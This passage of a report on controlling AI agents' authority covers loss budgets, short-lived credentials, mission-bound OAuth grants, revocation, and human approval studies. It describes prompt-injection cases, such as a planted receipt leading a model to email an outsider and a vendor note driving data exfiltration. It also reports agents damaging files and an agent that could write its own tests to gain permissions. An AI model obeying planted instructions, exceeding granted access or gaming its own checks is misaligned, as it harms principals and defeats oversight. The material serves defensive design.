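3. It checks whether the charge fits within the agent's own budget, the budget of the group of agents working on the same job, and the whole company's budget. If any of them is too small, it refuses the order or refers it to a person.
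4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three budgets at once and lets the order proceed.
5. It confirms the charge when the order completes, or returns it if the agent cancels.

The charge is deliberately set above the average loss, at the 95th percentile, which the actual loss should exceed in only 5% of cases. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, so the average loss is 25% of the value, and the 95th percentile is 52%. A $20,000 order therefore has an average loss of $5,000 and a charge of $10,400.

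### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and a separate limit restricted how often it could order. The company tolerated a total loss of up to $250,000 in a trading day of 1,000 ticks.

On an ordinary day, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase in any tick, and the median purchase is about $15,000. A price alert raises the chance to 5% for 50 ticks. On average, the agents propose about 24 purchases outside the alert and 125 during it.

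With only the individual limits, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance, even though no agent broke a rule. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged about $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance.

The 0.48 follows from how the charges work. At 52 cents per dollar, a $250,000 budget covers about $481,000 of purchases. Those purchases lose an average of 25 cents per dollar, or about $120,000 in total. The company therefore leaves about half its tolerance unused on average, in return for protection against runs in which recovery is poor.

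The company could instead divide the $250,000 equally, but each agent would get only $5,000, well below the median purchase. A shared budget lets the agents with something to buy use what the others don't need.

With individual limits, losses in the simulation reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 throughout, while losses rose in proportion to the number of agents. A real company would probably revise its limits long before it had 1,000 agents. Still, the result shows that limits that are safe for ten agents, as these were, can become unsafe as agents are added, even if nobody changes the limits.

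These results depend on agents reacting to the same event together. To check that assumption, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public agent tests. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. The agents ran separately, and the researchers grouped them afterwards as if they were one company's fleet. The recordings are therefore evidence that a shared trigger produces similar actions, but not of how large the resulting losses would be.

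### Split orders and late alarms

An attacker who controls several agents can avoid a $50,000 cap by splitting one large transfer into many smaller ones. In the simulation, splitting transfers moved $1.5 million past the individual limits and raised losses to 3.9 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, only $459,000 got through, however finely the attacker split the transfers, because ten payments of $5,000 use as much of the budget as one of $50,000. Limiting each agent to 5% of the shared budget reduced the total to $200,000.

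These figures assume that the company recovers an average of about 75% of stolen money, as it would for an ordinary purchase. If it recovered none of the $459,000, the loss would be almost twice its tolerance. Transfers to unfamiliar accounts would need a much higher charge.

A circuit breaker instead stops every agent once the observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were observed instantly, they ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 ticks, as long as the price alert itself, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance. An instant circuit breaker might be better than the shared budget, since it lets the agents use nearly all the tolerance before stopping them. But a company may not learn that a supplier has refused a refund until weeks after the order.

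### The useful work it refuses

A budget equal to the maximum tolerated loss allowed every routine purchase before the alert, but only 14% of the purchases the agents proposed during the alert. Some of the refused purchases might have been sensible, since buying before a price rise can save money. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases. Doubling it allowed more of the purchases proposed during the alert, but losses then exceeded the tolerated maximum in up to 33% of runs.

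The refusals do the most harm after the alert, when the agents have used up the budget and can't place even routine orders until it refills. An attacker could cause this stoppage on purpose, as with elastic least privilege.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested two ways to reduce this problem. The first gives each group of agents its own part of the budget, so that a misbehaving group can't use everything. With a sub-budget of 60%, the other group's completed work rose from 48% to 89%. The second lets someone approve extra actions from a separate, recorded allowance. Up to 50 approvals per budget period restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of approved exposure. However, 50 approvals in one trading day is a lot to ask of a person, and the simulation doesn't test whether that person would notice a bad order among them.

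### How often the budget refills

A loss budget still needs a period, because someone must decide when it refills. A budget of $1,000 a day and one of $30,000 a month allow the same total loss over 30 days, but a misled agent could lose $30,000 in the first minute under the monthly budget and only $1,000 under the daily one. An attacker who took $1,000 every day under the daily budget would still have $30,000 after 30 days.

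A budget that refills after a short period therefore limits bursts, but limiting a slow campaign takes a longer period. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a campaign spread over three periods. When the budget refilled at the start of each period, 72% of the campaign got through. A single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped the agents' work or made no difference.

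Combining a daily and a monthly budget is a reasonable compromise. With limits of $1,000 a day and $10,000 a month, a burst of misuse can lose at most $1,000 in a day, and a sustained campaign at most $10,000 in a month. The monthly limit has to leave room for ordinary work, though, because routine orders of $500 a day would exhaust it after 20 days.

Payment companies already offer overlapping spending caps, although these count the money spent, not the loss that remains after recovery. An example in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* limits an agent's card to $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. According to Stripe's *spending controls*, a company can also set one monthly limit across all of a cardholder's cards, so that several agents with separate cards can't each spend the full amount. Later tips and fees can still push the total over the limit. A cap in a single payment mandate doesn't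 cover the principal's other mandates, so it also needs a shared limit like this one.

If a daily budget of $1,000 refills at midnight, an agent can lose $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 two minutes later. A rolling budget prevents this by counting everything charged in the previous 24 hours.

The principal should also consider how long a loss could go unnoticed. If the office manager reviews purchases once a week, a budget of $1,000 a day lets an attacker take $7,000 before she looks. The possible loss is again speed multiplied by lifetime, with speed measured in dollars per day instead of actions per tick. She can reduce it by lowering the budget or reviewing purchases more often.

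### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget guarantees that total charges stay within the limit, but actual losses stay within it only if the charges are high enough. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and the account still showed no problem. When they quadrupled the charges, the agents could complete only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. The second error is expensive, but people notice it quickly because their orders stop, so it is safer to start with charges that are too high and lower them as evidence accumulates.

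Charging purchases accurately against a loss limit is worth the effort. In a mix of refundable and final purchases, agents completed 1.8 times as much work by value when the limit counted each purchase by type rather than at full price. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the types of purchase were more alike. But when attackers got final transfers classed as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

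Classifying actions is difficult even without an attacker. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five levels by how fully someone could undo their effects. Sufi then rated a sample, mostly by approving batches of suggestions from an AI system. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and six were lower. The second ratings could also be wrong, so these differences don't give an error rate. But if even some of the 67 higher ratings are right, a budget based on the original labels would deduct too little for using those tools.

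Undoing an agent's action can also do more harm later than it would have right after the action, as with the office manager's shared order list. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased changes someone else had made since.

Losses may also rise together. If the price alert was false, the company may want to return everything its agents bought just as suppliers are refusing returns from all their customers. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler modelled this by reducing average recovery during the alert from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although every charge fitted within the budget. A full budget allows $481,000 of purchases, which would lose about $361,000 if recovery were 25% on all of them.

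Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the program detected the problem almost at once. With a delay of five ticks, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten ticks was no better than leaving the charges unchanged. A company that can't detect the problem that quickly would have to set its charges from the start on the assumption that recovery will be poor, and accept that its agents will complete fewer orders.

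The 95th percentile can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent deletes old test environments, and 4% of them contain the only copy of data worth $100,000. Because the other 96% of deletions lose nothing, the 95th percentile is zero and the company's account is charged nothing. But the average loss is $4,000 per deletion, so after 25 deletions the company should expect to have lost $100,000. Expected shortfall, which averages the worst 5% of cases, would make the charge $80,000 per deletion. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the percentile because companies know it and it is easy to simulate, but their design would also work with other measures.

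Some losses are also hard to price, such as the months of customer data that Computing reports PocketOS lost. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for losses that don't convert easily into money. A company could set its budget for deleting production data at zero, so no agent could delete any without a person's approval.

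## Tasks that run for weeks: a long grant with short-lived credentials

A loss budget limits the damage an agent can do in a given period, but the principal still has to decide when the agent's authority ends. The usual advice is that authority should last as long as the task. Silverlock recommends this for credentials, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a similar recommendation. This works well for a ten-minute job, but in a six-week job the agent may use a permission once on the first day and still hold it on the last, after reading weeks of material that could contain planted instructions.

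*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem by counting the stale permissions an agent holds at each step, meaning those it has already used for the last time. Each stale permission held for one step counts as one unit of stale authority.

### Three steps by hand

Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs its own permission. The principal can grant all three permissions for the whole task, grant each one at its first use and leave it in place, or lease each one for a single step. The table lists the permissions the agent holds but doesn't need at each step.

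| Step | Task-long grant | Grant at first use | Step-long lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Early: change, send | None | None |
| Change the setting | Stale: read. Early: send | Stale: read | None |
| Send the message | Stale: read, change | Stale: read, change | None |
| Stale units | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| All unneeded units | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |

Granting each permission at first use halves the total, but only because the agent no longer receives permissions too early. The amount of stale authority doesn't change. MCP's flow for requesting missing scopes works the same way, since no step in it removes a scope afterwards.

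In this model, an agent with a task-long grant also keeps all three permissions after the task is over. Ending the grant exactly when the task ends would prevent this, but the three stale units that build up before then would remain.

### Twelve workflows and one live model

Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, in file storage, communication and cloud operations. Grants that lasted the whole task and grants made at first use both left an average of 13 stale units, while leases that lasted one step left none. An agent with every permission in its field also had 13 stale units, plus about 91 units from permissions its task never needed.

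The 13 follows from the lengths of the workflows. Every step needs a new permission, so a workflow of *n* steps leaves 0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1) stale units, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The published averages fit one workflow of each length from four to seven steps in each field. These workflows leave 6, 10, 15 and 21 units, an average of 13. The total grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so on the same assumptions a 40-step task would leave 780 units.

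Few long tasks need a new permission at every step. The office manager's agent reads catalogues until the end, so a six-week permission to read them doesn't become stale during the task and adds nothing to the count. Permission to open an account with a supplier, which the agent might use only in the first week, would be stale for the other five. None of the 12 workflows uses a permission twice, so we can learn little from the averages about tasks that combine both kinds of permission.

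The researchers also ran a small test with a live model, Qwen2 7B, which had to read an email, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt arrived after the reply with a planted request to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send that message in all 12 of those runs. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send, and failed in the three with step-long leases. It finished the required steps in all 24 runs.

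These results show that expiry can stop a misled agent without stopping its work, but they come from one simulated workflow and one small, older model. Repeated runs produced the same sequence of actions, so the nine successful attacks aren't independent evidence. The timing of the planted request also favoured the lease. If the request had been in the original email, the agent might have sent the message during the step that allowed sending, because the leases generally covered a type of action and not its details.

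A larger limitation is that the step-long leases relied on advance knowledge of each task. Yu and colleagues wrote every workflow themselves and gave the system a list of what each step would need, so they describe the result as an upper bound. During a real fit-out, nobody can be sure that the agent no longer needs a permission until the work is over.

### One approval, many tokens

Several designers separate the long grant from the short-lived credentials. The principal approves the task once, and the authorization server keeps a lasting record of that approval. The agent works with short-lived tokens, which the server issues only while the record remains valid. Without an oracle, the server could otherwise ask the principal to approve every step, which would cause approval fatigue over six weeks, or ask the agent what it needs next, which would let a misled agent choose its own permissions.

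*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) specifies such a record, called a Mission. For the office manager, the process would go as follows.

1. The agent's software sends the authorization server a structured description of the task: the goal, the services it needs and any limits.
2. The server works out which specific permissions the task requires.
3. The manager approves them. The server stores the Mission with two hashes, one for the task and one for the permissions, so that later changes to either are detectable.
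4. The server issues access tokens that contain the permissions and a reference to the Mission. A service can read the permissions from the token without contacting the server.
5. Before issuing or refreshing any token, the server checks that the Mission is still active. If it has expired or someone has revoked it, the agent gets no more tokens.

If each token lasts ten minutes and the agent works day and night, the server makes this check about 6,000 times in six weeks, although the manager approves only once. If she revokes the Mission at 14:00, a token issued at 13:59 could still work until 14:09. A service can prevent this by checking the token with the server before acting, which requires an extra request.

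McGuinness argues that neither a refresh token nor a record of the user's consent represents the approved task itself. With a Mission, the manager can withdraw every token for the fit-out in one place, as Alice needed to do when she cancelled her picnic.

By Yu and colleagues' measure, however, a Mission is still a task-long grant. The agent can request a token for any approved permission until the Mission ends, even if it has finished with that permission. McGuinness recommends a narrow Mission for each concrete task over one broad Mission for everything an agent does. The manager could go further and approve one Mission for ordering and another for closing old supplier accounts, creating the second only in the sixth week.

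Adding permissions also requires a new approval. If the manager wants to include a fifth supplier halfway through, she has to approve a successor to the original Mission. The agent can pass some of its permissions to a subagent, an agent that does part of its work, but the subagent can never receive permissions that the Mission doesn't contain.

The Mission controls which tokens the agent can get, but a separate system has to judge each action, because an agent with a valid token can still pay a duplicate invoice. McGuinness considers the Mission alone sufficient for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, but calls for a further check at the moment of use when an agent takes consequential actions on its own.

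### The agent mission and the state of the drafts

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) uses "mission" more loosely, to mean the objective that a user, a system or another agent gives to the agent, usually in ordinary language. The agent's side turns that objective into a list of required permissions before requesting access. The draft does not specify how to do this, and McGuinness wrote his proposal to fill that gap.

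The difference matters when a task changes. Under McGuinness's design, the server can compare a token request with a stored approval. If the mission exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the server has no such record to check and must rely on the ordinary OAuth grants it issued to the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues' draft is further along in the standards process. According to its IETF page, the IETF working group on identities for software in multi-system environments has adopted it, and a working group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced the original. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, but it doesn't make the text a standard.

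McGuinness's draft is an individual proposal from 6 July 2026 and will expire on 7 January 2027 unless he updates it. Its optional delegation feature depends on another unfinished draft, so McGuinness's draft can't become a standard before that one does. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an internet draft from April, also ties tokens to an approved mission, so developers who want to store missions don't yet have one agreed format.

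### Renewal by a person, by policy or by nobody

Suppose the office manager resigns in the third week. Her agent keeps refreshing its access token every ten minutes, because nothing in that exchange checks whether she still works there. The agent will keep its access until the grant expires or someone revokes it, as it would with a standing permission.

A short calculation shows why the quality of the check matters more than the length of the lease. Let *T* be the expiry period and *q* the chance that a renewal check detects stale authority. If the reason for the grant disappears at a random moment, the next check comes after *T*/2 on average. If checks succeed or fail independently, it takes an average of 1/*q* checks to detect the problem. Therefore:

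average stale time = *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

A weekly review that detects the problem half the time leaves stale authority in place for ten and a half days on average. If a ten-minute lease renews without a check, *q* is zero and renewal never ends the stale authority. Repeated software checks are also rarely independent. A program that doesn't look at employment records will miss the manager's resignation every time, even if it runs 6,000 times.

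Kasselman and colleagues recommend automatic renewal with a check on the agent's "posture", the state of its software and the environment it runs in. The system that issues credentials might confirm that nobody has altered the program and that it is running on an approved server. The results can determine whether the agent gets a new credential and how long that credential lasts. This protects against a compromised agent, but an agent that hasn't been compromised can pass every check while working for someone who has left the organization.

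They also recommend that services subscribe to security notices, including those reporting that a user's account has been disabled. A service that receives one should reduce the agent's access, for example by discarding stored tokens. The office manager's resignation would then stop the agent's work if her employer disabled her account and the notice reached every service the agent used.

| Renewal | What the check covers | If the principal has left | If the principal doesn't answer |
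|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token refresh | Whether the credential and grant are valid | Access continues until the grant ends or someone revokes it | Nobody asks her |
| Mission (McGuinness) | Whether the Mission is active | Tokens continue until the Mission expires or someone revokes it | The agent keeps its approved permissions but gets no new ones |
| Posture check (Kasselman and colleagues) | The agent's software and environment | Access can continue until a notice about her account arrives | The server should refuse a request that needs her confirmation |
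| Approval by a person | Whatever that person examines | The grant lapses unless a successor renews it | The grant lapses |

Neither draft fully solves the problem of a principal who is slow to answer. McGuinness leaves for future work a way to pause a Mission while it waits for human approval. Kasselman and colleagues suggest the phone prompt used in backchannel approval, but note that it wasn't designed for confirmations that become necessary halfway through a task. They also insist that a click inside the agent's own interface isn't enough, and that the authorization server has to record the approval and issue the permission.

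If nobody answers a renewal request, the server could withdraw the agent's permission to pay and edit but let it keep reading the catalogue, much as an agent under elastic least privilege falls back to its baseline. The agent could then keep comparing prices over the weekend and place its orders once someone approves the renewal on Monday.

A successor shouldn't inherit the grant without approving it. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed system for recording an agent's agreement to the rules of the services it calls, requires entirely new consent when the human principal changes. The same rule would suit the office fit-out, because the new manager may have different plans. It would also end the automated controller's existing authority when a house is sold.

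### Ending a grant when something changes

An expiry date is only a guess about when the reason for a grant will disappear. Surapani and colleagues call it "authorization decay" when a grant loses its justification during a long task. They warn about tokens that outlive the task, and about renewing too often or too rarely. A token can also expire in the middle of a transaction, so the agent's software should check the remaining time before starting one.

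The simplest event is the end of the task. If the fit-out finishes a week early, the agent keeps its authority for the last week of a six-week Mission unless someone revokes it. McGuinness's basic design has only three states (active, revoked and expired), but an optional extension lets a Mission be marked complete. Letting the agent report that it has finished is reasonable because the report can only reduce its authority. A misled agent might never send that report, so the Mission still needs an end date.

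Changes to instructions are harder to detect. Suppose the manager tells the agent in a chat to buy only second-hand furniture. The agent may obey, but the authorization server still has the original approval and will keep issuing tokens that allow the agent to buy new desks. To make the new limit binding, the manager has to replace the Mission or change the rules at the service that takes the orders.

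The agent itself may also change during a long task. *Anumati* records a hash of the model's name, its list of tools, and settings such as its standing instructions. When the hash changes, the earlier agreement may no longer count. Each service can choose whether to require renewal after any change or only after a new version, so a bank might be stricter than a weather service. But the hash doesn't measure how important a change is. Even a harmless adjustment to a setting changes the hash, and an agent could store a planted instruction in its memory without changing it.

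*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes listing in advance the changes to an agent that leave its grant in force. The list, called the transition envelope, might allow updates to the same model but not a switch to another provider. A change outside the list suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is minor. A separate ceiling, fixed when the user issues the grant, limits what the agent may ever do under it.

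Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions can shrink at any time, but they can grow only if the grant's conditions for doing so are met. The rule for each update is:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that only items on both lists remain. Suppose the ceiling contains reading, editing and paying, but the agent currently has permission only to read and edit. If its software proposes adding payment and deletion, the system removes deletion immediately because it isn't in the ceiling, and allows payment only if the required evidence is available. Only a new grant from the user can add deletion.

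The evidence must not come only from the agent. A coding agent that passes its tests may deserve more freedom, but if it can also write or choose those tests, a misled agent could qualify itself for that freedom. Zhang and Zhang conclude that such evidence can reduce exposure in ordinary use but not in the worst case, where the agent can still reach the full ceiling on its authority. Lowering the worst case requires something outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluator or a person's approval.

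The paper proves that no change to the agent can make its effects exceed the permission ceiling. An action's actual effects must lie within those an external monitor checked, which lie within the active permissions, which lie within the ceiling. The proof holds only if the monitor covers every protected action and correctly describes what each one does. If an updated tool secretly sends data to a remote server, the monitor's description of the tool is wrong and the guarantee fails. The result is formal, so its practical value depends on how well developers can build such a monitor.

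Zhang and Zhang point out that a coding agent enters a more dangerous phase when it goes from editing files to publishing them, even if its model and tools stay the same. This is the most useful case for the office manager, whose agent does the same when it finishes ordering and starts closing old accounts. Her grant could therefore let it read, edit and pay during the first phase and require a new approval at the start of the second.

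### When the safety evidence no longer applies

A principal may trust an agent because it passed tests under particular conditions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that has expired from evidence that no longer applies. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets last month and received a certificate valid for a year. If the market crashes, the certificate is still valid, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will trade now.

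Shajari proposes shrinking the agent's authority whenever current evidence no longer supports it. The trading agent might get lower limits, need a person's approval for each order or be restricted to making recommendations. Its authority can grow again if new evidence supports it, but never above the principal's ceiling. An expiry date on the certificate could not do this, because nobody can predict when the next crash will happen.

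The system must also deal with orders that it has already approved. In Shajari's example, the agent's authority has a version number, and the system approves an order under version 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the trading limit and advances the version to 42. When the order is about to be submitted, the system refuses it because its approval belongs to version 41, and the order needs a complete new approval. Without this version check, a worker program would submit the order because it had been approved earlier.

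Shajari tested the rules only for trading, in software with a simulated broker. In the tests, the program reduced and restored authority and refused out-of-date orders. The tests can't show whether a company would notice in time that its evidence no longer applied. A market crash, which appears in price data, is easier to notice than a gradual change in the invoices an office agent receives.

### Stopping work that the agent has handed on

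Revoking a Mission stops the agent from getting new tokens, but some of its work may already be in another system's queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* compares three ways of stopping such work. In each test, a worker program has an action ready before anyone tries to stop it.

| Method | Runs | What happened to the waiting action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task and receive confirmation | 2 | It took effect in both |
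| Also stop issuing new authority under the old approval | 1 | It took effect |
| Also make the receiving service refuse the old approval | 2 | The service refused it in both |

The refusal also held in one run after a restart and in another when an outdated copy of the program tried to act. A confirmation of cancellation was poor evidence that the work had stopped, because it showed only that the request had arrived. The waiting action still had everything it needed to go ahead, and blocking it at the service that would carry it out stopped it.

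Shutting down every program that worked for the agent could also stop work that is still approved. Suppose the same delivery program handles orders for the fit-out and for the company's sales team. If the manager cancels the fit-out, the program should drop her orders and continue with the others. The proposed method lets shared work continue only if another current approval is enough by itself, and the system must record the switch to that approval. Otherwise, a cancelled fit-out order could go through under the sales team's permission.

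The method reports that authority has ended only if every registered service has blocked the old approval and accounted for any work it had already accepted. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the system waits. This is a better default than treating silence as success, but one supplier without a suitable interface can prevent the manager from ever getting a definite answer.

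All 17 test cases produced the expected results, including cases with missing evidence and messages still in transit. They ran in a purpose-built test system with no real outside providers, so they test the method's logic but not how actual suppliers or banks behave. The method also doesn't undo actions already taken. If a supplier accepted an order before it blocked the old approval, the manager still has to cancel the order under the supplier's terms.

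## Do people catch bad actions when asked to confirm them?

Step-up demands, bank authentication and lease renewals can all end with a person reading a request and pressing a button. These checks protect the principal only if she refuses bad requests. Researchers can test this by mixing bad requests with ordinary ones and measuring the catch rate, the share of bad requests that people refuse. They also have to count refusals of legitimate requests, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also blocks the agent's legitimate work.

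### One simulated day, three permission designs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of controlling an assistant in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Yan registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Every participant supervised the same simulated day, in which the assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and evening follow-up work. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

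One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had already screened the actions. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Before the day began, the third group wrote a policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

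| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic screening | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own policy | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The policy group blocked the least. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the screening group's rate, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

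The policies blocked so little mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both of the day's private-data actions were overreaching, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

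Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier intentions. Before the day began, they had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of these actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never", but her "ask" rule later made the assistant ask her to confirm the action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreaching, even if the user might welcome it. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight and 21% agreed to a public post saying the user was travelling, so participants were clearly distinguishing between actions. They also had none of their own money or privacy at stake.

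All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company that judged its approval screens by customer satisfaction would have missed the difference in protection.

### Why the approval rates don't show leniency

In an exploratory analysis, Yan looked only at the overreaching actions that participants saw in a prompt. Participants approved 40.3% of these when they had to decide on every action, 46.1% with automatic screening and 66.8% when they had written their own policy. These percentages cover different sets of decisions, so they don't show that writing a policy made people more lenient. Everyone in the first two groups judged all seven actions, while people in the policy group judged only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. A participant who wanted to keep the assistant out of her messages would have chosen "never" in her policy, and the 66.8% would not include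 her refusal.

Suppose six of ten people would approve a purchase and four would refuse it. If all ten see a prompt, the approval rate is 60%. If three of the four who object write a "never" rule instead, seven people see the prompt and six approve, so the rate rises to 86% even though nobody has become more lenient.

This selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The policy group's rules triggered a prompt for 199 of its 245 overreaching actions. If participants had refused all of the other 46, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, a higher share than in the other groups. But the designs also differed in when people made decisions and in how many harmless prompts they saw, so the experiment can't show that writing the policy was the cause.

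Recruitment also complicates the comparison, because Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the policy group alone. Without the later recruits, the result for blocking was similar, with the policy group 25 points below the group that approved each action, but only 16 people were left in the policy group.

### When every step looks harmless

Yan's participants could judge each action from its description, but that isn't always possible. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note causes the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The user already allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knows where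 the report's contents came from can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens using this example and others like it. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
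|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

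Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Some of that improvement may be specific to the experiment, because the first two screens left out the user's restriction, which a real user might remember setting.

The combined statement on the last screen showed, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the restriction. The log contained the same facts, so comparing the two screens tests whether arranging them differently helps. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined statement than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The combined statement may well be better than a log, but the study is too small to establish that. For violations that depended on a connection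 across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

The more informative screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. That seems worthwhile when half the requests are malicious, as they were here. But if only one request in 100 were malicious and people behaved as they did with the last screen, they would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for every malicious one they caught. They would probably also become less alert, as Hossain and colleagues warn, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic for ordinary use. The researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

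### What approval rates in ordinary use can show

When Anthropic first described its automatic check for Claude Code, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its later figure, mentioned earlier, is 97%. Neither figure shows that users were careless, because when dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate barely distinguishes perfect review from none at all. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request and approves the rest approves 99.9% of requests, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

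Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. They reject only 3% of single commands, but this difference is weak evidence that they read plans more carefully, because rejecting a plan may just be the normal way to ask for changes.

To measure how often people catch bad requests, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session of the trial with paid testers with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

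The 13.6% is far below the catch rates in the other two experiments. Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching actions when they judged every one, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen. The tasks differed in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that Anthropic's testers were busy with coding work and saw a single bad request among many harmless ones. The other participants had little to do except judge requests, and between a third and a half of those requests were bad. Ordinary use is more like the Anthropic test, although people protecting their own data may be more careful than paid testers.

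### What goes wrong, and what practitioners say they do

Some damage happens without any confirmation prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Users could not recover from the damage in 40% of the cases where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible.

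User review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (some reports are in both groups), a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the user can't learn from even a careful reading of the prompt.

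These counts show how approval fails but not how often, because users who stopped a harmful action at the confirmation prompt had much less reason to post a public report than users whose agents did damage.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

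About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If so, people could be paying little attention on average but much more to the few requests that matter. But these answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a plainly dangerous command.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. Software that offers to make a permission permanent after ten approvals may be basing that offer on careless clicks.

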